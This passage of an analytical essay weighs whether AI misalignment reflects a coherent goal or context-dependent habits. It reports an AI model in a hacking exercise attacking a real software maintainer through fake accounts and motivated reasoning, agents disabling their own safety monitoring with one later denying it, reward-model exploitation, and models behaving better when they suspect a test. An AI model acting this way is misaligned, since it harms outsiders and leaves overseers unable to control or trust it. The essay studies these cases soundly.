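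Results from Dubiński and colleagues count against the simple version of the explanation. They retested models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. The models again seemed fine on the standard questions, but when the question came in a message about preparing class materials, the GPT-4.1 models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. GPT-4o showed almost none of this effect. If the innocent request had fully explained the insecure code, training should have left no malicious character to bring back.

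Another experiment shows that the cues can be crude. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions that asked for answers in an unusual format, with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. A model tested in that format gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then tried "inoculation", which means adding an instruction during training that makes the odd behavior seem appropriate, in this case "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested with that instruction, most of the inoculated models gave the name Hitler almost every time, but they rarely or never did so without it, even in the unusual format.

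The models also often gave the character's name after the opposite instruction, never to adopt any unexpected characters. A system that chose its character by working out what the user wanted would not do this. Similar wording seems to have been enough to trigger the character. After "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never gave the name and others gave it in up to 90% of answers, although their training differed only in the random seed.

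Dubiński and colleagues speak of "conditional personas", and we can write the idea as a formula. Let wₖ(s) be the weight that situation s gives to character k, with all the weights adding up to 1, and let Pₖ(a | s) be the probability that this character would give answer a. The model's probability of giving that answer is then

Σ wₖ(s) · Pₖ(a | s)

where the sum runs over the characters. This looks like the rule for entangled heuristics, except that each unit is now a whole way of behaving instead of a small tendency. A cue in the prompt changes the weights. While a character is active, it might plan competently and find new routes to what it wants, much like the subagents that Richard Ngo thought shard theory neglected. Evidence of planning within one conversation would then not show that the same goal operates in the next.

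These results come mostly from fine-tuning on text that another model or a person wrote. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers it had produced itself, the exact inoculation instruction led to misaligned answers about 12% of the time, compared with about 22% after training on another model's answers. Two altered versions of the instruction no longer had any effect. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own output, so the cues it creates may be narrower than those in most of these experiments. However, training on their own answers helped only one of two other models.

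### A hidden aim that reached untrained cases

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the single aim of exploiting flaws in reward models, the separate networks that developers often use to score a language model's answers during training. They first taught the model about a list of invented flaws, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit only some of them. The model also exploited the others, though training had never reinforced those behaviors.

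Knowing about a flaw was enough for the model to act on it, which is the result a separable objective predicts most directly. If U gives a high score to whatever reward models rate highly, then learning about a new flaw changes the system's estimate of what an action will achieve, and its behavior changes without further training. If the model had instead learned a separate habit for each flaw, we would not expect it to act on flaws left out of training.

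The character explanation can still account for this. The model may have learned to write as an AI that panders to reward models, with everything it learned about their flaws becoming part of that role. Researchers could test the explanations by teaching the model that reward models no longer favor chocolate. A planner aiming for high scores should stop adding it immediately, even in the kinds of recipe it was trained on. A model acting from habit would probably keep adding it for a while. A model playing a role might do either, depending on whether the role included adapting to changes in what reward models favor.

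The design also favored a unified result more than the insecure-code experiments did, because the team supplied one idea that connected all the trained behaviors and made sure the model knew which other behaviors that idea implied. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can acquire something close to a general aim, but not that ordinary training produces one. Extending the aim to more flaws is only a modest kind of generality. A stricter test would check whether the model took unfamiliar steps toward higher scores, such as looking for flaws that nobody had told it about.

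### A false map or a wrong goal

In both kinds of experiment, researchers deliberately trained a model toward bad behavior. Arghal and colleagues did no further training on GPT-OSS-20B and gave it a goal in the prompt. It always fetched the key when a door blocked its way, but it also made detours toward keys that had no use. The Keys and Chests agent also collected keys it couldn't use, but reward had taught it to collect keys. The language model's tendency to seek keys probably came from text about games, so it would predate the competing goal in the prompt.

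When two equally short paths led to the goal, a key on one of them also lowered the model's success rate, from 75.5% to 71.4%. If the model had given keys a small fixed value and planned well, it would have collected the key without a detour and reached the goal just as often. But with only about 100 runs of each kind, a gap of four percentage points could easily be chance.

The detours might also come from a false belief. The prompt explained what keys and doors were, so the model might have picked up a key in case it had overlooked a door, which would be a sensible precaution if it read the grid poorly. Adding a line to the prompt stating that the grid had no doors would test this. If the detours stopped, they came from the belief, and if they continued, the model was drawn to the key itself.

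The model represented its grids imprecisely. The decoder that Arghal and colleagues trained on its internal activity identified about 70% to 75% of the squares correctly. It usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their real positions, but it often missed walls. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves were right on the decoded map, ranging from 88% in grids with few walls to 37% in full mazes. The imprecise map therefore explains many of the errors in open grids but fewer of those in mazes.

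The decoded map may not be exactly what the model believed. If it were, the model's moves should fit it better than they fit the real grid, but they fit it slightly worse. On average, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map and about 87% on the real one. The researchers suggest that their method was too strict, because it picked a single square for the goal when the model's activity was consistent with several neighboring ones. When they allowed up to ten candidate positions, the moves fit the decoded maps better than the real grid, but a more permissive map would fit almost any behavior better. A useful control would be to decode maps from unrelated moments and count how many of the model's wrong moves would be optimal on those maps.

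The team also tried to change the model's moves by replacing its activity with activity recorded on a grid where the goal or the model was in a different place. This worked only when they changed every layer at once, and only at certain places in the text. Editing single layers at the points where they had decoded a map did nothing, so they couldn't show that the model used the map there to choose its moves. The cheese-maze edits did move the mouse, but they might have worked only by changing where it detected cheese.

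### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

The grid model's mistakes were harmless, but a language model's may not be. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The test environment was connected to the internet, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs.

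In the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and set up fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The model's written reasoning referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise, so a false belief about them could explain the attack.

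To find out, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the run in a simulation. Models on long tasks periodically replace their record of past work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the model continue from there, 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

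After about four clarifications, the model answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

Suppose that the model is a planner that weighs the attack's usefulness F against the harm. If p is its estimate of the probability that the maintainer is real, and H is how much it minds harming a real person, it attacks when

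F > p · H

Judging by the model's answers, the clarifications raised p, which should have made the attack less attractive, but the rate stayed the same. This could be because H was so small that the attack was worthwhile even when p was close to 1, or because the estimate that guided the model's actions differed from the one it gave when asked.

On the first explanation, the model has a fixed goal of completing the task, with little concern for strangers and much more for explicit orders. Its answers to the questions are then no evidence against a separable objective, because whether an attack would harm someone is a factual question that a planner can answer correctly without caring about the result. The gap between the model's words and actions would resemble the mismatch between the CoinRun agent's critic and actor, where the critic's forecasts don't control what the agent does.

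But a planner that didn't mind the harm wouldn't need to convince itself that there was no harm. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave more bad arguments than any other model in the comparison. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every instance they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, in 90% of its answers, the model treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the target was staged, though many human programmers keep such files. The longer it worked on the task, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated, even when its summary included all the clarifications.

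The researchers call this a form of "motivated reasoning". In the planner's formula, P(s′ | s, a) is supposed to depend only on evidence, but here it seems to have shifted toward whatever made the task permissible. This would be an entanglement between what a system wants and what it believes, which neither the maze studies nor the Sokoban studies looked for. It would also make false beliefs a weaker excuse, because a belief that changes to suit the goal is partly a product of the goal. Correcting such a belief with more information may not work.

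The habit-based explanation of the second possibility is simpler. Training models to answer ethical questions well may have strengthened caution mainly in conversations, while training them to complete long tasks may have strengthened persistence mainly in the middle of tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues think the inconsistency could come from this uneven generalization, but they had no access to the details of Anthropic's training. Across the models they tested, explicit reasoning about real-world harm appeared in 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack, which suggests that harm often didn't come up in the reasoning unless someone asked about it.

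Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models, Mythos 5 and two others from Anthropic. The apparent size of the gap between stated and enacted values therefore depends partly on how researchers ask about the stated values.

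A useful further experiment would offer the model a legitimate route to the data that was about as likely to work as the attack. A planner that cared even slightly about the maintainer should take the legitimate route. In the incident, other approaches had already failed, so any such concern would have prevented the attack only if it outweighed the whole value of finishing the task.

### Persistence, obstacles and the knowledge of being tested

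The same team also tested eight models on 100 invented scenarios of this type. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it didn't go through with an attack. The GPT models are from OpenAI and the others are from Anthropic.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not completing an attack |
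|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 had the same rate for different reasons. If their written reasoning reflects what stopped them, GPT-5.5 might attack once it became skilled enough or the obstacles were lower, while Opus 5.5 might not. Mythos 5 tried one approach after another and gave up mainly when nothing worked, which is how a planner with a fixed aim should behave. Habits tied to particular obstacles don't easily explain this much persistence. A more general habit of trying something else whenever an approach fails would explain it, though, and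 training on long tasks would presumably reward that habit.

The lower rates of Anthropic's later models may not show progress, because those models were also more likely to identify the scenario as a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, its behavior depends on context, but that isn't evidence for entangled heuristics. A planner with a bad goal would behave well under observation to keep its chance of pursuing the goal later, and a model with a habit of behaving well in tests would look the same. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also difficult to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it correctly wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated.

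A model can also have good grounds for a false belief. Anthropic separately examined four incidents in which its models reached real systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, so it was reasonable at first to treat the targets as simulated. Their behavior as signs of the real internet accumulated is more informative. Anthropic, like AISI, found that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased toward the convenient conclusion. It found no single cause for the bias, which has decreased in later models. Anthropic also used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged, and found no other cases as serious as these four. Such conduct seems to be rare in the activity it scanned, even if it is common in scenarios designed to provoke it.

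In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents weakened its safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one of the agents later denied doing so. The agents had taken routine instructions as permission. OpenAI thought this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents kept pursuing a task with no further aim, but had no explanation it found satisfactory.

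Over-persistence fits both accounts. A planner whose U rewards only finished tasks will remove a monitor that is in its way, as it would any other obstacle. An agent that often earned reward in training by clearing whatever blocked its work could also remove the monitor, without considering what it was for. The denial is harder to interpret. It could be a deliberate attempt to avoid correction, which would suggest an aim beyond the task, or an inaccurate report of the kind language models also produce about harmless matters.

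Two cases are too few to decide between these explanations, but OpenAI could replay them with small changes, as AISI did with its incident. If an agent weakened the monitor only when the monitor blocked its task, that would support over-persistence. OpenAI could then vary the obstacle to see whether the agent responded to being blocked or to familiar signs of being blocked. If the agent also weakened a monitor that was not in its way, over-persistence could not fully explain its behavior.

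## Whether failures become more coherent as systems become more capable

The systems discussed so far may be a poor guide to more capable ones. On a third view, each account is right about a different stage. Training first produces entangled heuristics, and once a system can plan and think about its own motives, a coherent goal gradually comes to control its behavior. Behavior that changes with context would then be typical only of early systems. The "hot mess" theory predicts instead that behavior fits a single goal less well as systems become more intelligent.

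### How habits could turn into a goal

Ruthenis's *Value Formation* describes the third view step by step. The agent starts with many heuristics, each of which recommends an action in response to part of the situation. Together, these heuristics get the agent a fair share of the reward, but the environment is too complex for fixed reactions, so training adds a general search.

Ruthenis gives two reasons to doubt that training would aim this search directly at the reward. First, the agent may have no concept of what determines its reward, just as people in the Stone Age had no concept of genes. Second, much of the agent's knowledge is stored in its heuristics as tendencies to act, which the search can't access. An agent that suddenly ignored its heuristics would lose this knowledge and perform worse, and training favors changes that help right away. So the heuristics still control the agent's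 behavior at first, including how it uses the search. A fear, for example, might trigger a search for ways to escape, or keep the search from considering certain plans.

The search gains control gradually, as the agent uses it to study the heuristics. The agent observes when each heuristic becomes active, imagines how it would react in other situations, and infers what it tends to achieve. Then the agent looks for a purpose that several heuristics share. Ruthenis calls this value compilation.

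A household robot might have habits of closing doors and drawing curtains, both of which earned reward because they kept the house warm. If the robot concludes that it wants a warm house, the habits become means to that end. Suppose its owners move to a house where winter sun comes through the windows. A robot with only the habits still draws the curtains, while one that has compiled its values into the goal of a warm house opens them. The same process can remove a safeguard. In one of Ruthenis's examples, a person who shrinks from murder decides that what they really dislike is people dying, and becomes willing to kill a serial killer.

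A single goal would have practical advantages over a collection of heuristics. Heuristics that take turns controlling the search undo each other's work, and going through a long list of them before acting is slow. A broad goal also still applies when the cues that heuristics depend on are missing. For example, someone who wants others to get what they prefer could still make moral judgments in an alien civilization, where someone who knows only the norms of one small culture would not know how to. The argument that varied tasks favor planning is similar, but this one is about the goal of the planning.

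The final goal would be hard to forecast because it depends on the order in which the agent combines its values. Ruthenis imagines someone who enjoys looking at spiders and reading about them, but also fears them and lives where there are few. This person concludes that they like spiders. After moving somewhere full of spiders, they may decide that they like them only from a distance. If the fear had been active from the start, they might never have formed a general liking for spiders.

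Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* gives a similar account, in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Utilitarians, for example, start from ordinary moral intuitions and come to care mainly about maximizing welfare. The process balances simplicity against conservatism, the tendency to keep existing values. An AI that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might come to value power over the world. Values that don't fit the new one can lose nearly all their influence, as when someone who once valued honesty for its own sake becomes a utilitarian and lies whenever it is useful. Ngo uses this account to explain how goal-directed agents arise from heuristics, a question he thought shard theory neglected.

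Ngo suggests that an AI might not systematize its values until after a distribution shift, because unfamiliar situations may trigger the process. He compares this to a politician who thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election. If he is right, a tester who examined the AI before the shift would find no broad goal because none existed yet, and a forecast based on its training history could be accurate until the shift and then fail.

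Ngo calls the idea speculative and describes an opposing process. Suppose an AI values acquiring resources in general, and its developers then train it where money is the only resource. Valuing money alone would earn the same reward and might be simpler, so the broader value could disappear. He also expects AIs to systematize their values less than people do, partly because the human brain is much more limited in size and data and so needs simple values more.

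### Merging values or adding exceptions

Ruthenis later moved away from the model in *Value Formation*. In a reply to Ngo, Ruthenis noted that people mostly systematize their values when they deliberately do moral philosophy, which has little in common with a training algorithm. An agent that values X, Y and Z for their own sake also has no obvious reason to start valuing some W that sums them up. It could use W as a shortcut in calculations and keep checking the results against X, Y and Z. For example, an agent that cared only about Alice and Bob might work to improve the whole economy for their benefit without caring about anyone else.

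Ngo answered that separate values are often too vague to settle hard cases. Someone with several moral rules may have no procedure for deciding what to do when the rules conflict, or even what counts as lying. He thinks a highly capable mind would notice that parts of its thinking didn't make sense and correct them. Ruthenis replied that people with conflicting rules still act, by following whichever rule matters more to them at the time.

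Another participant in the discussion suggested that an agent could simply add an exception that gives one rule priority over the other in that kind of situation. Chess experts' rules seem to develop this way, becoming more fine-grained and full of exceptions as the player improves. I think this is the central issue, because an agent that handled every conflict this way would become more context-dependent as it became more skilled.

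The need to act quickly also leads to exceptions, as with the bond trader who relies on rules of thumb. Every real mind has limited computing power and experience, so Carlsmith expects even somewhat superhuman AIs to remain "sphexish" to some extent. He adds that scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training to gain power later, may require cleaner goal-directedness than the training tasks do. A schemer has to drop its good behavior later, so that behavior can't consist entirely of fixed habits.

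### A survey of intelligence and coherence

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed the hot mess theory after noticing that people, apparently the most intelligent creatures on Earth, pursue inconsistent goals and sabotage themselves. Language models also seemed to him to fail in ways that depended on small details of wording or on chance, and almost never because they were pursuing some other clear goal.

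To test the theory, he recruited 14 volunteers with research experience in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed 60 entities: machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five volunteers then ranked all 60 by intelligence. Six ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed utility function could explain an entity's behavior and how far the entity was from being a self-undermining "hot mess". Nobody did both rankings, and he didn't tell the volunteers his hypothesis.

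In Sohl-Dickstein's survey, entities that volunteers ranked as more intelligent tended to rank lower for coherence. This held separately for living creatures, organizations and machine learning models. The volunteers largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the coherence question differently. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot experiment and its results suggestive.

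Readers of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* pointed out that its survey measured opinions about coherence. A simple system can look coherent because its behavior is easy to describe. Sohl-Dickstein used a thermostat as an example of high coherence and low intelligence, but a thermostat seems to pursue a goal only in the narrow settings it was built for. An oak tree is similar, since it wouldn't learn to pull a lever that gave it water. By the standards of the lamp tests, both are closer to habit than to planning.

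The choice of entities could also have produced the pattern for organizations. If organizations become well known by being either very intelligent or very coherent, a list of well-known organizations will leave out those with neither quality. The two qualities will then tend to look opposed within the list even if they are unrelated in general.

Other readers objected that incoherence offers little protection against a powerful agent. For example, people are less consistent than amoebas but kill many of them with bleach, often without noticing. Sohl-Dickstein had made the related point that an entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If total capability rises from 10 to 100 while that fraction falls from 80% to 20%, effective capability still rises from 8 to 20.

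He also acknowledged that sufficiently intelligent systems might examine their own behavior and make themselves more coherent, much as the third view predicts. He would treat it as a warning sign if intelligence and coherence started increasing together. The survey can't rule out such a reversal, because it included nothing more intelligent than people and their institutions.

### Measuring how consistent the errors are

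Sohl-Dickstein and other researchers later replaced opinions with measurements. Using their split of a model's error into bias and variance, Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share that comes from variance:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Bias is the distance from the average output to the correct output, and variance is the average squared distance of the outputs from that average. The table shows three systems that should always output 0.

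| Outputs | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 or 2, equally often | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| −1 or 1, equally often | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The team usually ran each task at least 30 times.

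On tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, variance made up a larger share of the error. Harder tasks usually take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same task. They split the attempts at each science question at the median reasoning length, and the attempts at each software task at the median number of actions. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

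Longer reasoning may not itself cause incoherence. When the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning may instead be a sign that a model is having trouble with the task or has gone off track. Averaging several answers also reduced the variance, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

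The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, larger models' errors were somewhat less consistent, but this trend was noisy.

In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Each network learned to predict the optimizer's next step, then had to continue from its own predictions. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, and their bias shrank faster than variance. The team concludes that the networks learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

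This result is only indirect evidence about goal misgeneralization. The optimizer had one objective throughout, so nothing in the training encouraged a proxy goal. The benchmark tasks also weren't designed to separate an intended goal from a proxy, as CoinRun was. In CoinRun, agents repeatedly made the same error when researchers moved the coin.

Hägele and colleagues also distinguish two sources of bias. A model may depart from its training objective, or the objective may differ from what the developers intended. The researchers believe their tasks had little of the second kind of bias. They worry that it would come to dominate as models improve if developers specify the objective badly, which would make failures more consistent.

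### What the measure leaves out

Low incoherence doesn't show that a system has a single goal. Suppose a robot should go north, but it always goes to the lamp in a blue building and to the stairs in a red one. It makes the same error every time in each building, so its incoherence is 0 in both. Its overall incoherence is also 0, because the measure calculates the variance for each task separately before adding the results. Yet the robot's apparent goal changes with the building, as entangled heuristics predict.

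High incoherence doesn't show that a system lacks a goal, either. A model might aim only to avoid the correct answer to a four-option question, and pick one of the three wrong answers at random. If we calculate bias and variance from squared errors, its incoherence is 1/3. A model with no aim that guesses at random among all four options scores 1/2, which is not very different. One critic of the study similarly noted that the best strategy in many games is partly random, so an excellent player could score as highly incoherent.

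When the outcome is either success or failure, the incoherence score also depends on how common failure is. If a system fails with probability p on a task, its squared bias is p² and its variance is p(1 − p), so its incoherence is 1 − p. A failure that happens in 1% of runs therefore scores 0.99, whatever caused it. Across many tasks, the score depends on how the failures are distributed. A model that fails each of ten software tests 10% of the time scores 0.9, while one that always fails the same test and passes the other nine scores 0, even though both have the same overall failure rate.

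In the hacking exercises with Claude Mythos 5, measured incoherence depends heavily on the starting point. The model's nine failures in 43 runs give an incoherence of about 0.79, while the replays in which it always continued the attack give 0. The two figures don't describe quite the same failure. Still, many chance events in a long task can determine whether a model reaches a certain situation, and the model may then behave very consistently there.

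### Criticisms and replies

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that the study's technical use of "incoherence" differs from the word's ordinary meaning. Under this usage, a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. A model that almost never errs could count as highly incoherent if its few errors varied, even though it might be very good at pursuing goals. The research team agreed in a reply that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues use "error incoherence" and describe its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent.

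RobertM also thought the paper had overstated the results for size. In another family of models, Gemma 3, larger models were more consistent on four of five groups of questions and only slightly less consistent on the hardest group. Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of the three main comparisons showed incoherence rising with intelligence. But those two were the 2023 survey and the imitation of an optimizer, so neither is strong evidence about large language models. Sohl-Dickstein put more weight on the results for length, which he called extremely robust.

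Some critics found those results unsurprising. They argued that harder tasks cause more ordinary mistakes but have no particular reason to cause more pursuit of wrong goals, so the share of error due to variance should rise with difficulty. Comparing attempts at the same question answers part of this objection. However, another critic noted that a long argument may support more of the possible answers to a question than a short one. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, whichever model was answering.

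The disagreement about future systems is harder to resolve. Hägele and colleagues argue that a vanishingly small fraction of all possible dynamical systems (systems whose state changes over time by some rule) optimize a fixed objective. RobertM objected that systems that write grammatical English are also a vanishingly small fraction, yet training produces them. Sohl-Dickstein agreed that every useful property takes work to train. In his view, the open question is whether the remaining errors of a powerful but imperfect system will come mainly from pursuing the wrong outcome or from pursuing no consistent outcome. He expects measured trends to predict this better than thought experiments do.

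One reader defended the study's relevance with an argument close to the separable account. If a system's skills generalize further than its intended goal, it should usually know which action best serves its wrong goal and have no reason to vary its behavior. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence against this combination, but only in the situations researchers have tested. Sohl-Dickstein counts a scheming AI as a clear case of bias because it consistently achieves an outcome its developers don't want. But if it behaved well until a test gave it an opportunity to act on its hidden goal, the errors measured before then would be only its ordinary mistakes.

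### Consistent preferences and inconsistent behavior

Studies of language models' stated preferences seem to support the third view. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) had models choose between outcomes, such as a 10% fall in global poverty and some alternative, and tested whether a single utility function could account for their choices. It found that more capable models had more coherent preferences.

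*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated this kind of test on seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.6-Plus. It fitted a separate ranking for each model in each of four areas: religion, animals, countries and policy. The rankings predicted 94.4% of choices not used to fit them, and no model fell below 88.9% in any area. Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, averaged 93.6%, so high consistency doesn't require an especially large model.

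A fixed ranking, like the maze agents' consistent choices among objects, could come from either a planner or a set of habits with fixed strengths. The ranking also need not control what a model does. The same paper used the rankings in behavioral experiments and reports a gap between the models' utilities and their behavior. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), models chose between actions with uncertain results. The preferences researchers inferred from these choices described the models' later actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences did.

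These findings are compatible with the results on incoherence. A model can rank outcomes consistently when asked to compare them, then make varied mistakes during a long task. The third view would be right about behavior only if the ranking guided the model's actions as well as its answers across different contexts.

One way to test whether failures become more coherent as systems become more capable is to reword a choice without changing what either option leads to. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) includes a choice between two medical treatment programs and varies the description of the people one program saves. A planner that understood both descriptions and cared only about the patients should choose the same program each time, while a system relying on heuristics might respond to the wording. If heuristics give way to a coherent goal as models become more capable, rewording should affect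 their choices less, including when they have to act on them.
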